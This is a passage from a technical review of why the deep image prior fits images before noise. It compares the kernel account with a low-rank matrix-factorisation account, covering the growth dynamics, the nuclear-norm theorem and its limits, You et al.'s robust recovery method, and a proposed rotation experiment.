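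The review of computed tomography restates Tachella and colleagues' conclusion about the optimiser, noting that the theorems on linearised networks hold only for gradient descent, which almost nobody uses in practice. Liang and colleagues also attribute the gap between theory and practice to Adam. Neither source repeats the nine-picture comparison, so the evidence for the size of the gap still comes mainly from one set of experiments.

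### Low-rank matrix factorisation as a rival explanation

Another explanation treats the network as a product of matrices instead of using its Jacobian at initialization. In the simplest case, the image is a square matrix X of pixel values, written as X = UU^T, where U has many more columns than the rank of X. *Robust Recovery via Implicit Bias of Discrepant Learning Rates for Double Over-parameterization* (You, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) suggests that the U-shaped network of the deep image prior is a multi-layer, nonlinear extension of this product.

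Gradient descent on U prefers matrices of low rank, which are sums of a few simple patterns, each the product of a column profile and a row profile. If U starts very small and the steps are tiny, the strength x of a pattern whose strength in the target is y grows at the rate

dx/dt = 2x(y − x).

The growth is proportional to x, so a pattern stays near zero for a long time and then rises quickly. Starting from x = 10^(−6), a pattern of strength 1 reaches half its final size at time 6.9, and a pattern of strength 0.1 at time 58. When the strong pattern is half fitted, the weak one has reached 0.004% of its final size. In a linear model whose squared singular values differ by the same factor of ten, the weak pattern would have reached 6.7%.

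The factorised model therefore separates strong from weak patterns more sharply than a model with a fixed J, because J grows with U, as it does in the two-parameter model ab when a and b start small. The order in which it learns the patterns also depends on the target, whereas a frozen kernel ranks them independently of the target.

The same arithmetic suggests why the network learns noise late. For a 512 by 512 image with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, noise of standard deviation 25 on the 0–255 scale has a largest singular value of about 4.4. A uniform grey image of brightness 0.5 has a singular value of 256. Strong components of the image therefore grow many times faster than any component of the noise, while weak ones grow at rates similar to the noise.

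The main theorem concerns incomplete measurements, y_i = ⟨A_i, X⟩, where each A_i is a known matrix. As the starting size shrinks to zero, gradient descent with infinitesimal steps ends at the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) among those that match the measurements and have no negative eigenvalues. The proof requires the A_i to be symmetric and to commute with one another (A_i A_j = A_j A_i). The theorem does not cover inpainting, because the matrices that pick out individual pixels do not all commute. For example, the matrices for entries (1, 2) and (2, 3), made symmetric, do not commute.

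Alkhouri and colleagues (2025) compare the kernel and factorisation accounts. The kernel account requires a very wide network. The factorisation account requires a two-layer linear network, partly fails with nonlinear activations and does not include the effect of large width. They suggest that the factorisation account captures an effect of depth that the kernel analysis misses, but their one experiment on a real network compares the network only with the kernel.

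You et al. use the factorisation to design a method for pictures with some badly corrupted pixels. They add a second over-parameterised term, g∘g − h∘h (where ∘ is entry-by-entry multiplication), to absorb the corruption, and train it with its own learning rate. In the matrix model, the ratio of the two learning rates acts as the strength of a penalty, so the user can set the balance between picture and corruption without changing the loss. In their experiments, an ordinary deep image prior with a robust loss needed either early stopping at a width of 192 channels or a carefully chosen smaller width of 64. Their method needed neither. These results show that the factorisation is useful for designing methods, but not that the network itself favours low rank, and You et al. acknowledge that a low-rank model cannot fully capture natural images.

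The factorisation account also leaves two of the earlier results unexplained. Chakrabarty and Maji's network learned the slower of two waves first even though both had the same amplitude, so the order cannot depend only on the strength of each pattern in the target. The account assumes gradient descent, so by itself it does not explain why the autoencoder scored 15.0 dB with gradient descent and 29.2 dB with Adam.

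Rotating an image would help to distinguish a preference for low rank from a patch-similarity filter. An image with a vertical edge between a dark half and a light half has rank one, because every row is the same. Rotating the edge by 45 degrees gives the image a very high rank without making it rougher. A network that prefers low rank should fit the vertical edge much sooner, whereas one that acts as a patch-similarity filter should fit both at about the same speed, because the patches along either edge look alike.
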